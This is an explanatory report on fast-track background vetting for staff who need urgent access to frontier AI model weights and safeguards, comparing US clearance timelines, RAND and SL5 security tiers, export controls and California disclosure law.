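# Fast-track vetting for urgent access to frontier AI systems

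## Access, vetting and the cost of waiting

Vetting means checking a person's identity, record, ties and conduct, both before they get access to something sensitive and while they have it. Fast-track vetting means deciding sooner than usual whether to grant that access. Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their day, need some form of fast-track vetting because a thorough check takes weeks or months, and some repairs and investigations cannot wait that long. These companies publish little about how they vet their own people, so most of the evidence comes from older fields, especially US government security clearances.

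In a hypothetical case, an AI developer finds a fault on a Friday evening in the software gateway that guards the weights of its newest model. The gateway is meant to check every request to read the weights, block large copies and log each request, but since an update that afternoon it has let some requests through unchecked and unlogged. The staff on duty cannot fix it. An engineer hired eleven days ago can, because she built the gateway at the firm that supplied it. The security team has confirmed her identity and searched criminal records, but it has not yet spoken to her former employers, looked into her finances or foreign ties, or decided whether to trust her. That work will take about seven more weeks. To repair the gateway she needs full control of it, which would also let her switch it off. The developer could take the servers offline instead, but then everyone who depends on the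 model would have to stop work.

### Kinds of access to a model

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A frontier model has terabytes of them, and they hold most of what its developer paid for. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief avoids that cost but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer put in before release, as Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and weights.

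People who talk about "access to a model" may mean any of four things, and the danger differs a great deal between them.

Most users reach a released model through a chat window or an API, which lets other programs send the model text and receive its answers. The model stays on the developer's servers. A hostile user can try to get it to help with an attack, or can collect its answers in bulk to train an imitation. RAND lists the second technique, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model. But the developer can monitor the user's traffic, limit it and close the account.

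Testers and some staff use models that the developer has not released. The interface may look the same as the one customers use, but the model may be more capable than anything on sale, and its filters and refusals may be unfinished. A hostile tester could therefore get help that no customer will ever get. She could also tell a competitor or a government what the developer plans to release. But she cannot take a copy of the model, and the developer can end her access.

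Permission to read or copy the weights is harder to undo, because nobody can revoke a copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Most jobs that involve the weights do not require free access to the whole file, and RAND recommends software that lets engineers work with the weights while making it hard to take them out. The size of the file also helps, since moving terabytes out of a building is easier to notice than moving a page of code.

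Another power is the ability to change safeguards: the gateway, the logs, the list of who may enter, and the filters on the model's answers. The engineer in the invented case needs this power. If she is hostile, she can leave a second, weaker way in, turn off the log that would have recorded its use, and let somebody else copy the weights a month later. She might also damage the model. Thiergart worries about covert sabotage that is very hard to detect and has only a gradual effect at first. Control over safeguards seems the hardest of these powers to police, because the person who holds it may also control the evidence of what she did.

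RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorized to access model weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A very short list reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but it also makes it more likely that nobody on the list will know how to fix the gateway when it fails.

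The same 2024 study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, meaning people who use access given to them to steal, leak or sabotage. It is the first level meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable at the time. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, gave her own guess that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but that guess is now well over a year old. The levels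 deal with the theft of weights, so a high level does not ensure protection against an engineer who wants to tamper with the model.

### The six steps of vetting, and where the time goes

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues for people applying to work for the US government, lists up to six steps. Applicants for less sensitive posts skip some of them.

1. An employer makes a conditional job offer and, if the post requires it, sponsors the person for a clearance. Applicants cannot start the process themselves.
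2. The applicant fills in a detailed questionnaire and, for some posts, gives fingerprints. Where the post requires prints, the investigation cannot begin without them.
3. The agency reviews the answers and searches databases on credit, identity, citizenship and crime. Some agencies then let the person start work, or issue an interim clearance. Both are forms of provisional access, which is access before the full checks are finished.
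4. An investigator verifies the answers, collects records and, where the post calls for it, interviews the applicant, references and other contacts.
5. An adjudicator weighs the file and decides whether the person is eligible. Adjudication is a judgement about the facts, and investigators take no part in it.
6. The agency enrols the person in continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that repeat for as long as the person stays in a position of trust.

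A person who passes all these checks gets access only if the agency also grants the clearance and the person has a proven need for the particular information.

An AI company could easily copy the order of these steps but would find their content harder to copy, because the third step uses federal financial and law-enforcement databases that a private employer cannot search at will. The list still shows any employer how the steps add verification depth, meaning the number of independent facts the checks have confirmed and the quality of the sources. After the third step, the agency has the applicant's own account and any database records. It doesn't consult people who know her until the fourth step.

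*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) puts vetting at a month or two for low-risk posts and several months or longer for clearances. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* tells applicants to expect nine to twelve months on average. Two sets of government figures split the wait by stage. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported the latest figures for defence contractors, and *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on another jobs site, reproduces an official table for the whole federal workforce.

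| Average days | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, Top Secret, 2026 | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Contractors, Secret, 2026 | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| All federal high-risk posts, July–September 2025 | 12 | 168 | 40 | 220 |
| All federal moderate-risk posts, July–September 2025 | 4 | 68 | 37 | 109 |

The table is not enough to conclude that the bottleneck has moved from investigation to adjudication, because its contractor and government figures are not directly comparable. The contractor figures average every case, while the government's 2025 reporting left out the slowest tenth. The populations also differ. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit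 for Congress, also warns of significant reliability problems in the underlying data.

High-risk investigations did get faster on a like-for-like measure. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the fastest 90 per cent took 108 days on average in the last quarter of 2025 and 67 days in the spring of 2026. The Council wants the whole vetting process for high-risk posts to take 75 days, but the fastest 90 per cent of cases took 148 days in the first quarter of 2026.

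These figures all count elapsed days and don't separate work from waiting. An adjudicator is unlikely to spend 126 days working on one file, so the file presumably sits in a queue for most of that time. If so, much of the delay adds no knowledge about the applicant.

### Moving a case up the queue, or postponing its checks

A fast track is any route that gives a decision sooner than the routine one. The term covers two practices that have little in common except speed.

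An organisation can move a case up the queue. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations, charges civilian agencies $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, the most expensive of its five tiers, and $6,361 for the same investigation with priority (DCSA, 2025). The customer pays 8 per cent more to get the same checks sooner. Other people's cases wait longer as a result, and the advantage disappears once everybody pays for priority. Priority also cannot make former employers respond to investigators any faster.

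Careful paperwork also saves time without doing harm. The Performance Accountability Council found that investigators reject 2.9 per cent of application packages, for missing fingerprints among other reasons, and that each rejected package takes an average of 12.5 days to correct.

The other practice is to grant access first and finish checking afterwards. DCSA's price list also has an entry for this, the "High Yield Check", which is a set of automated record searches. The agency that orders it uses the results to decide whether to accept the risk of letting someone start before the remaining checks are complete. DCSA doesn't charge for it, but the agency has to accept some uncertainty, because each deferred check (one that the routine requires and the fast track postpones) leaves a fact about the person unconfirmed.

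US government agencies routinely let people start work before their vetting is finished. In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers being vetted do not have to wait for a final decision before they start. For high-risk posts, the preliminary decision took 24 days on average in the spring of 2026, a small fraction of the time for a final one. Both numbers are uncertain because only about half of agencies had recently sent in data, and they do not all measure in the same way. The 80 per cent figure is also a weak guide to vetting for access to model weights, because it includes many low-risk jobs, and letting a new clerk start early is much less risky than handing over a developer's gateway.

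Provisional access can also continue after the reason for it has ended. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an essay by a former US intelligence official, discusses the interim clearances of up to six months that the White House authorised in January 2025. The essay cites a press report that an aide worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process. The author accepts that a new administration cannot leave posts empty for half a year, but he objects to interim access that continues while the underlying investigation is stalled.

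An organisation should therefore know whether it is moving an applicant up the queue or skipping checks. A form that says only "expedited" doesn't show which. For a researcher who needs an unreleased model next month, a place at the front of the queue may be enough, and the developer loses nothing by trying that first. It will not help the engineer on Friday night, because even if her wait fell from seven weeks to one, the gateway would stay broken for that week. Her case depends on whether the developer can postpone some of her checks and accept the gap in vetting until they are done. Government emergency rules deal with that kind of decision.

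### Two ways to be wrong

The developer can err by admitting someone who should not have access, or by keeping out someone who should while the harm grows.

Admitting the wrong person is the mistake that gets most of the attention, with good reason. RAND's experts differed on many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Full vetting reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because people with honest records can still misuse their access later. The harm from a wrong admission depends mainly on the kind of access. An impostor with a customer account is a nuisance the developer can soon shut out, but one who has copied the model weights keeps them permanently.

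The second mistake leaves less evidence. IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo* covers a House hearing in February 2026 at which Congressman Kweisi Mfume complained that engineers and scientists wait months or even years to serve. "If we can't clear people, we can't complete our missions," he said. A Government Accountability Office official said that a Top Secret clearance takes over 200 days, 80 per cent longer than the government's goal. This is evidence of delay and frustration, but nobody at the hearing seems to have put a figure on the harm that followed.

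The best testimony on AI companies comes from Thiergart, who calls US clearance processes "too slow to be workable for the AI industry". She campaigns for the strictest level of security, so she has no obvious interest in lax vetting. She adds that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, though her numbers are informal. Walsh and colleagues note that a clearance requires citizenship, so those staff could not get one however long they waited.

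In the invented case, refusing the engineer access is not necessarily safer. The faulty gateway exposes the same weights that a dishonest engineer might steal, and an intruder already inside the network has more time to take them the longer it stays open. Making the engineer wait therefore also risks losing the weights, though the security officer may feel that she has taken no risk. The officer could also grant less access than the engineer asked for, if that is enough for the repair. The engineer might read the gateway's code that night and tell a fully vetted colleague what to type, then wait the seven weeks to get control herself.

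## Matching routine checks to what a person could do

The newly hired engineer is a problem because her job requires checks that the security team has not finished. The developer can't tell how large that gap is unless it has already decided which checks each kind of access requires. US agencies decide this for each position. According to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, an agency chooses the level of vetting based on how much damage someone in the position could do. A federal regulation, eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, sorts national security positions into three levels on that basis. Because the level is set by the position, an applicant with a spotless record gets the same investigation as anyone else applying for the same position.

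An AI developer can copy this by listing the access rights its staff hold, rating the worst harm each permits, and assigning checks to match. This part of government practice is easy to adopt because it requires no legal powers beyond those a private company has.

### Listing access and rating harm

The list of what each person could do should be drawn from the developer's systems rather than from job titles, because a "research engineer" may be able to copy a model at one developer but only send it text at another. The list should show who can query which models, read or copy weights, change a filter, delete a log, or approve somebody else's request. It should also show who can obtain more access. For example, an IT assistant who can reset a researcher's password effectively has the researcher's access too.

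The security team can rate the harm by assuming that the person is hostile and competent, then asking what she could do before anyone stopped her and whether the developer could undo it. How trustworthy she seems should not affect the rating, since the checks exist to find out whether she can be trusted.

Existing controls can lower the rating. If the system requires a colleague's approval before weights move, one dishonest engineer cannot move them alone. But the lower rating holds only while the control works, and in the invented case the control failed. The colleague also has to be trustworthy. Public Technical Identifiers, which operates the master key that authenticates the internet's domain-name system, relies on rules that no one may act alone. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that negligent personnel security would jeopardise those rules.

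For the last stage, assigning checks, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article published in July 2026, proposes three grades:

1. Most employees need only status and list screening. In practice that means finding out whether someone is a foreign person under US export law (broadly, not a citizen, permanent resident or protected person) and whether government lists of restricted people include her name.
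2. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for cyber abilities or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, also need a review of their substantive foreign contacts. The idea comes from US arms-export rules, which look at regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a person may pass technology on.
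3. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards need more rigorous scrutiny. Just Security suggests adapting SEAD-4, the guidelines that US adjudicators apply to clearances, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among other things. A detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting would support the judgement.

This is a proposal, and Just Security cites no AI developer that has tried it. It also deals mainly with foreign staff. Its most basic checks, status and list screening, would not show that a US citizen had three convictions for fraud, so a general scheme should add a criminal-record search where the law allows one.

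### Four roles, worked through

The table applies the method to four jobs at an imaginary developer. It follows Just Security's grading but adds the criminal-record search and, for the evaluator, some extra checks.

| Role | What the access permits | Worst harm | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | Email, calendars, ordinary business files | Leaked plans; a foothold for an attack on colleagues | Identity, export status, government lists, criminal record |
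| Researcher querying an unreleased model | Logged conversations with a model that customers cannot use | Early help with an attack; disclosure of what the model can do | All of the above, plus a review of substantive foreign contacts |
| Evaluator of weapons-related abilities | A model with weakened refusals, and a record of its most dangerous answers | Weapons knowledge that nobody can take back | The researcher's checks, plus interviews with references and an export review before testing |
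| Engineer able to move weights | Copying the whole model between machines | Permanent loss of the model | The evaluator's checks, plus a detailed questionnaire, a financial review, a SEAD-4-style judgement and continuous vetting |

Office staff are probably the easiest to grade, but also the easiest to overlook when their duties change. An office manager who takes over the badge system moves to a different tier, even if her title and desk stay the same.

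The researcher gets a lighter check than the engineer because the developer can cut off her access, though that helps only if somebody reads her logs.

Just Security puts the evaluator on the same vetting grade as the researcher. There is a good argument for a higher grade, because her job is to draw out the answers that safeguards normally block, and if she reads a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous, she will still know it after her account is closed. But few people have the expertise for this work, and every additional check risks losing some of them. Interviews with references seem worth that risk, though a developer whose tests produce only scores rather than readable answers could skip them.

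The engineer who can move model weights gets the heaviest checks because copying them can't be undone. The engineer in the Friday emergency should get the same checks because she would control a safeguard, but so far she has passed little more than the checks for office staff.

A developer that finds a vetting tier too expensive can also reduce the access that requires it. For example, if an engineer needs to start transfers of model weights but never needs to choose where they go, a system that fixes the destinations would reduce the harm she could do and might justify lighter vetting.

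### The SL5 Standard's five levels

The industry task force that Thiergart co-leads has proposed a stricter scheme. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as version 0.1, is meant to protect AI systems against the most capable states. The task force imagines an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

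Under the draft, a developer assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most sensitive models and to critical security infrastructure. The developer reviews each position every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The office staff in the example would be at SenL-1 and the engineer who moves weights at SenL-5. The draft leaves full definitions to a companion document, so the right level for the researcher and the evaluator is less clear.

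Everyone fills in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that the US government uses for clearances. The employer checks the answers against the sources a private company may lawfully use, and at SenL-4 and SenL-5 also interviews the person and her references. A receptionist would have to disclose much more under the draft than under Just Security's proposal. That may be sensible against a billion-dollar intelligence operation, which could well recruit a receptionist. A developer with more modest security aims would collect a lot of private information for little benefit, and would then have to protect it.

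Obligations also grow with the level. Staff at the bottom two levels sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. SenL-3 staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, SenL-4 staff must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff are also under restrictions that continue after they leave. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lower levels to intensive monitoring of how SenL-5 staff use the most restricted systems.

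The developer rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and sooner if they move to a higher level or if monitoring raises a concern. The levels therefore differ much more in the depth of the checks than in their frequency. Both intervals are well under the five-year maximum between checks at Public Technical Identifiers.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the areas that house the protected systems without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Even a SenL-4 employee needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, as does a visiting repair technician.

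Thiergart and colleagues give two options for vetting people at the top level. A developer can run the five-level scheme itself, which they call the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, or it can involve the government through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They leave open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5. Experience may not settle this, because an employer doesn't learn about the spies it failed to catch. This doubt is one reason they want two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to authorise critical operations on the weights.

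In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also have not settled what counts as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens, or for offices abroad. They ask whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy law in California and Illinois.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

A scheme that grades people only by their access to models and weights will miss algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are among the most valuable things a developer owns. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An employee can pass on an important technique in a short conversation, and a visitor can read it off a screen, so the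 list of access rights should include meetings, documents and whiteboards.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A developer can choose a different level for each, such as protecting its weights against leading intelligence agencies but its insights only against opportunistic hackers.

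Background screening of new hires starts at ISL3 and covers relevant roles, such as security staff and researchers who work closely with the insights. The employer also makes random checks on how they handle sensitive material, and uses software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags departures from it.

At ISL4, staff need approval for some foreign travel and must report any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. The employer correlates building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. People in powerful roles must also take holidays and rotate duties, because a colleague who takes over their work may notice anything they have been hiding.

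At ISL5, only people cleared under a single national system have access to the protected insights, which are not routinely shared with foreign-national staff. Nobody may work on the insights remotely, and some staff may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the operational restrictions allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. If a developer at ISL5 applied the same rule to its gateway, it would have to keep the new engineer out on Friday night, however serious the outage.

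These levels describe what protection against a given attacker would probably require, and RAND does not recommend that every developer adopt them. The experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying are primary risks to insights. But RAND also relies heavily on dividing up the secrets. If a foreign service places someone inside a developer at ISL4, the barriers should confine that person to one area of research.

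### What AI companies disclose about their own checks

Public Technical Identifiers shows how much an organisation can publish about vetting without obvious harm. Its published policy covers checks of criminal history, professional references and financial records, as far as national law permits. It also lists the findings that count against a candidate, including any past conviction for a computer crime and, within the past five years, a conviction for perjury or a pattern of unpaid debts. If a candidate's country restricts some checks, the organisation may ask for professional references instead. Everyone in a trusted role also signs a declaration about past dishonesty.

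Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are much harder to assess from outside. Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reviewed the security commitments of two of them. Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 is below the first level meant to stop insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo is well informed, as first author of RAND's study of model weights, but he is also arguing for the government to fund stronger security. His essay is over a year old, and it covers the companies' promises about systems, which may differ from what they do.

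Neither Nevo nor Just Security describes how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind checks its own staff. Neither covers whether weights engineers undergo reference interviews, how often the companies repeat their checks, what findings would disqualify someone, or whether people can start before their checks are complete. Just Security notes that company-level figures on foreign-born and foreign-educated researchers are not public.

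The companies may do some vetting. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests interest in the subject. But the draft says that a contributor's name does not imply endorsement, and their contributions are not evidence that any of the companies follows the draft's rules.

A company could disclose its tiers, the kinds of records it searches and the interval between checks, but withhold the warning signs its investigators look for, because publishing everything would help an attacker prepare.

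### Deemed exports and technology control plans

US export law adds a test for foreign staff that has little to do with trust. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country of nationality, which lawyers call a deemed export.

AI models complicate the rule because they can produce controlled information on request. Just Security argues that a model's output can sometimes count as controlled technology even when the model itself isn't controlled. An evaluator who asks an unreleased model about weapons is more likely to receive such output than a colleague who uses it to tidy up code. The government can also control access to a model directly. In a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department briefly barred the company's foreign staff from accessing two models.

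Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have for decades handled deemed exports with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in these plans. Just Security proposes that AI developers adapt them by recording what staff ask a model and what it answers, since a log of opened files would miss information the model generated.

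Some foreign staff will still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for the risk that the person will pass the technology on. Nationals of partner countries can receive some technology without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The arms-export rules are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Since a developer can't always predict which rules a model's answer will fall under, it may have to keep some employees out of weapons-related evaluations.

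While a licence application is pending, the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work. On a fast track, a developer may accept the risk of an unfinished reference check, but it cannot proceed without a required licence. If the engineer on Friday night is a foreign person and the gateway contains controlled source code, showing her that code without a required licence would break the law, however honest she is. The developer should determine each employee's export status at hiring, so that nobody has to do it during an emergency.

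### California's disclosure law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs background reports that an employer buys from an outside agency. The employer must notify the candidate of the report in writing and get her written permission. CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports* explains that the notice must name the agency, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, and include the candidate's right to inspect the agency's file on her and obtain a copy.

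The Act is broader than its federal counterpart. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth, explains that the federal definition of an investigative report covers information from interviews with neighbours and associates, while California's covers information from any source. An employer that breaks the rules can owe $10,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

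This creates a difficulty for counterintelligence. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded a group that works against economic espionage. In his April 2026 *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, quoted by Just Security, he objected that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A spy who read her assessment would learn what the investigators had noticed, and the people she spied for could prepare the next candidate better.

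The objection has force, but the law already allows some secrecy. The 2009 version of the California Civil Code let agencies withhold the identity of sources consulted only for the report, unless the matter went to court. The candidate could see what somebody had said about her without learning who said it. The Code also treats reports differently when an employer suspects misconduct, though this will rarely help with routine screening, where there is no suspicion yet.

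Just Security suggests that Congress could override these procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, or that the government could keep the secret material and send the company only a recommendation. Nevo also proposes exemptions from employment law and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. A secret recommendation would solve Lyons's problem, but a candidate whom the government had confused with somebody else could lose her job without ever finding out why. Any such exemption should therefore cover few roles and include some way to challenge a mistake.

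### Judging conduct or excluding by nationality

Developers and governments disagree about whether foreign staff should have any access to the most sensitive systems. Just Security favours judging people by their contacts and conduct. It notes that even under arms-export rules, nationality alone does not prohibit access if the employer relies on a host-government clearance or screens the person's foreign ties.

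It also argues that exclusion could push foreign researchers towards competitors abroad, including China, which actively recruits them. It cites one estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and another that 38 per cent of those who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. A ban would affect fewer people than these figures suggest, because many foreign-born researchers are now citizens or permanent residents, and some foreign-educated ones were born American. Still, developers would plainly lose staff whom they could not easily replace.

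The first argument for exclusion is that checks have limits. A US employer may be unable to verify what a candidate did in a country whose government controls the records. That government can also threaten relatives who still live there, and even someone who has always been honest may give in. A trained agent's intelligence service will have arranged an innocent travel history for her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that planted operatives remain difficult to detect, and regard a cleared workforce as a more direct, though imperfect, defence.

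Officials have taken such arguments seriously. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) records a hearing on foreign staff at US national laboratories, and Just Security cites a report that administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models. In Fox News, Macias (2026) relays Lyons's account of a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company. The theft shows that the danger is real, but it is weaker evidence for a ban on foreigners, because conduct-based rules also target people who build a rival business on an employer's secrets. The SL5 draft, for example, limits second jobs and requires staff to report foreign contacts.

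A ban can also miss threats, since foreign intelligence services can recruit citizens. A developer that treated a US passport as proof of loyalty might check its American engineers less carefully and become easier to steal from.

On this evidence, conduct is the better basis for vetting in most roles, including most work with unreleased models. Exclusion is easier to defend for a few jobs where the law forbids access, or where the developer expects a determined state attack and cannot verify the person's past. Even then, the developer should first consider whether a foreign specialist could do the work without being able to copy the weights or disable their protection.

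## What each check finds and what a quick decision leaves out

A developer that postpones checks needs to know what each one could have found. On Friday night, the developer has confirmed the new engineer's identity and found no criminal record. That is weak evidence that she won't steal the weights, because someone planning a first theft may well have a genuine passport and no convictions. Nobody has spoken to her former colleagues, who might know something worrying about her, or reviewed her foreign ties, which might show whether anyone else pays her.

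### Nine checks compared

The last column of the table follows US practice for interim clearances, as described in two ClearanceJobs articles. William Henderson, a retired federal investigator, wrote the first in 2011. Merton Miller, a former deputy director of the government's investigations bureau, later described the requirements for an interim Secret clearance. Official statistics give durations only for whole stages of vetting, so the durations for single checks are rough estimates for an applicant with ordinary records.

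| Check | What an employer can learn | Source | Rough duration | Before provisional access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and citizenship | Whether she is who she claims to be, and her nationality | Passport, birth and immigration records | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Questionnaire | Her own account of jobs, debts, drug use, arrests and foreign contacts | The applicant | Days to complete and review | Yes |
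| Fingerprints | Arrests under any name, if the police reported them | FBI | Days | Yes |
| Criminal databases and police files | Offences that the fingerprint search missed | Courts, state and local police | Minutes for a database, weeks for local files | Some national databases; local police files usually later |
| Credit | Debts, defaults and bankruptcies | Credit agencies | Minutes to days | For interim Top Secret, but not necessarily for Secret |
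| Employment and education | Invented jobs or degrees, unexplained gaps | Former employers, universities | Days to weeks | No |
| Foreign ties | Relatives, money, business and regular contacts abroad | The applicant, people who know her, travel and company records | Weeks to months | Only what she declares |
| References | Conduct that never reached an official record | Colleagues, friends, neighbours | Days to weeks | No |
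| Interview | Explanations for gaps and contradictions | The applicant, questioned by an investigator | Hours, often after weeks of waiting | Rarely for clearances; sometimes for other posts |

Citizenship is the only item Miller considers complete. An official can confirm it from documents, but a passport doesn't show whether its holder is loyal or under foreign pressure.

Fingerprints link a person to arrests under any name she has used. Miller warns that the FBI's files are incomplete, because they depend on what state police forces send in. He would add name searches and enquiries in the places where the applicant has lived, worked and studied. An AI developer usually has to rely on a commercial search of court records, which misses convictions in any county it doesn't cover.

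A credit report is quick to get and may show that someone badly needs money. It is much less useful for an engineer who moved to the country last year or who owes money to somebody abroad.

Checking jobs and degrees exposes invented careers, but many employers will confirm only dates and a job title. The developer could learn that the engineer worked for the gateway's supplier without learning that the supplier suspected her of taking its code. A former colleague might mention the suspicion. Applicants name referees who like them, so a good investigator asks each referee who else knew the applicant. In an interview, the investigator can also ask the applicant about contradictions. This helps honest applicants too, because they can explain, for instance, that a criminal record belongs to someone else with the same name.

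Foreign ties are the hardest to check because no single record lists them. The investigator starts with what the applicant declares, then compares it with her travel history, company registers and what people who know her say. A private employer can do some of this, but it can't read her messages or look into a foreign bank account.

### Current waits for the slower checks

US agencies took an average of 148 days to finish vetting people for high-risk posts in the first quarter of 2026 and 85 days for moderate-risk posts, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Preliminary decisions took an average of 23 and 8 days, respectively. If those averages describe roughly the same people, someone could work in a high-risk post for about four months before the government finished checking her, or in a moderate-risk post for about eleven weeks. The Council projected that full vetting would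 take 146 and 82 days in the spring.

The averages for completed vetting leave out the slowest tenth of cases. High-risk investigations in the spring averaged 67 days without that tenth and 82 with it, so the slowest tenth must have averaged more than 200 days. Some of those applicants probably have long foreign histories that are difficult to verify. An AI developer with many foreign staff should therefore expect more of these slow cases than the government gets.

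The same difference in method explains at least part of an apparent slowdown in clearances for defence contractors. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The later figures of 243 and 197 days include all cases.

Waits could still get longer. The Performance Accountability Council reported in its supplementary figures that DCSA had 98,000 unfinished investigations in January 2026 and more than 152,000 in the spring. The data problems that GAO warned of are extensive. According to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide on a jobs site, GAO found that 36 of the 42 official timeliness statistics it sampled were inaccurate.

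### Relying on what applicants say about themselves

According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, officials decide on interim eligibility as the investigation begins, after reviewing the questionnaire and other files. Miller said that when officials granted an interim Secret clearance, they had proof of citizenship, the result of the fingerprint search, and local personnel, medical and military police records. He said the local records rarely contain anything about a person with no government past. Investigators also had to have opened a case, but this gave officials no information about the applicant. For most other questions, including debts, drug use and foreign influence, officials had to trust the questionnaire.

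A quick decision often comes before credit reports, references and a proper review of foreign ties. An applicant can therefore pass despite having lied about a debt, committed misconduct that never led to an arrest, or left a foreign business partner off the form.

Dan Payne gave the most alarming account of the danger in September 2017, when he directed the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency that then handled interim clearances for defence contractors. "I've got murderers who have access to classified information," he told an intelligence conference, adding that rapists and paedophiles also held interim clearances. Riechmann (2017), in *Security clearance backlog has led government agencies to issue risky interim passes*, reported that Payne did not say how many criminals his agency had found, whether their crimes were recent, or whether any of them had mishandled secrets. Payne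 was arguing for faster investigations, and he also said that without interim clearances "nothing gets done".

A member of Congress asked Payne for details, and his reply for the Defense Security Service was much less dramatic than his speech. In 2017 the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which makes the final decision in disputed cases, denied clearances to 486 contractor staff. Payne's agency had earlier granted interim clearances to 165 of them, of whom 151 had problems that they did not disclose and that the initial checks missed.

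He described a man who received an interim Secret clearance in 2015 after leaving a serious conviction off his form. Police had charged the man with the felony rape of a child, and a court convicted him of a reduced charge. The FBI checks did not show the arrest, but investigators later found it through a check with local police.

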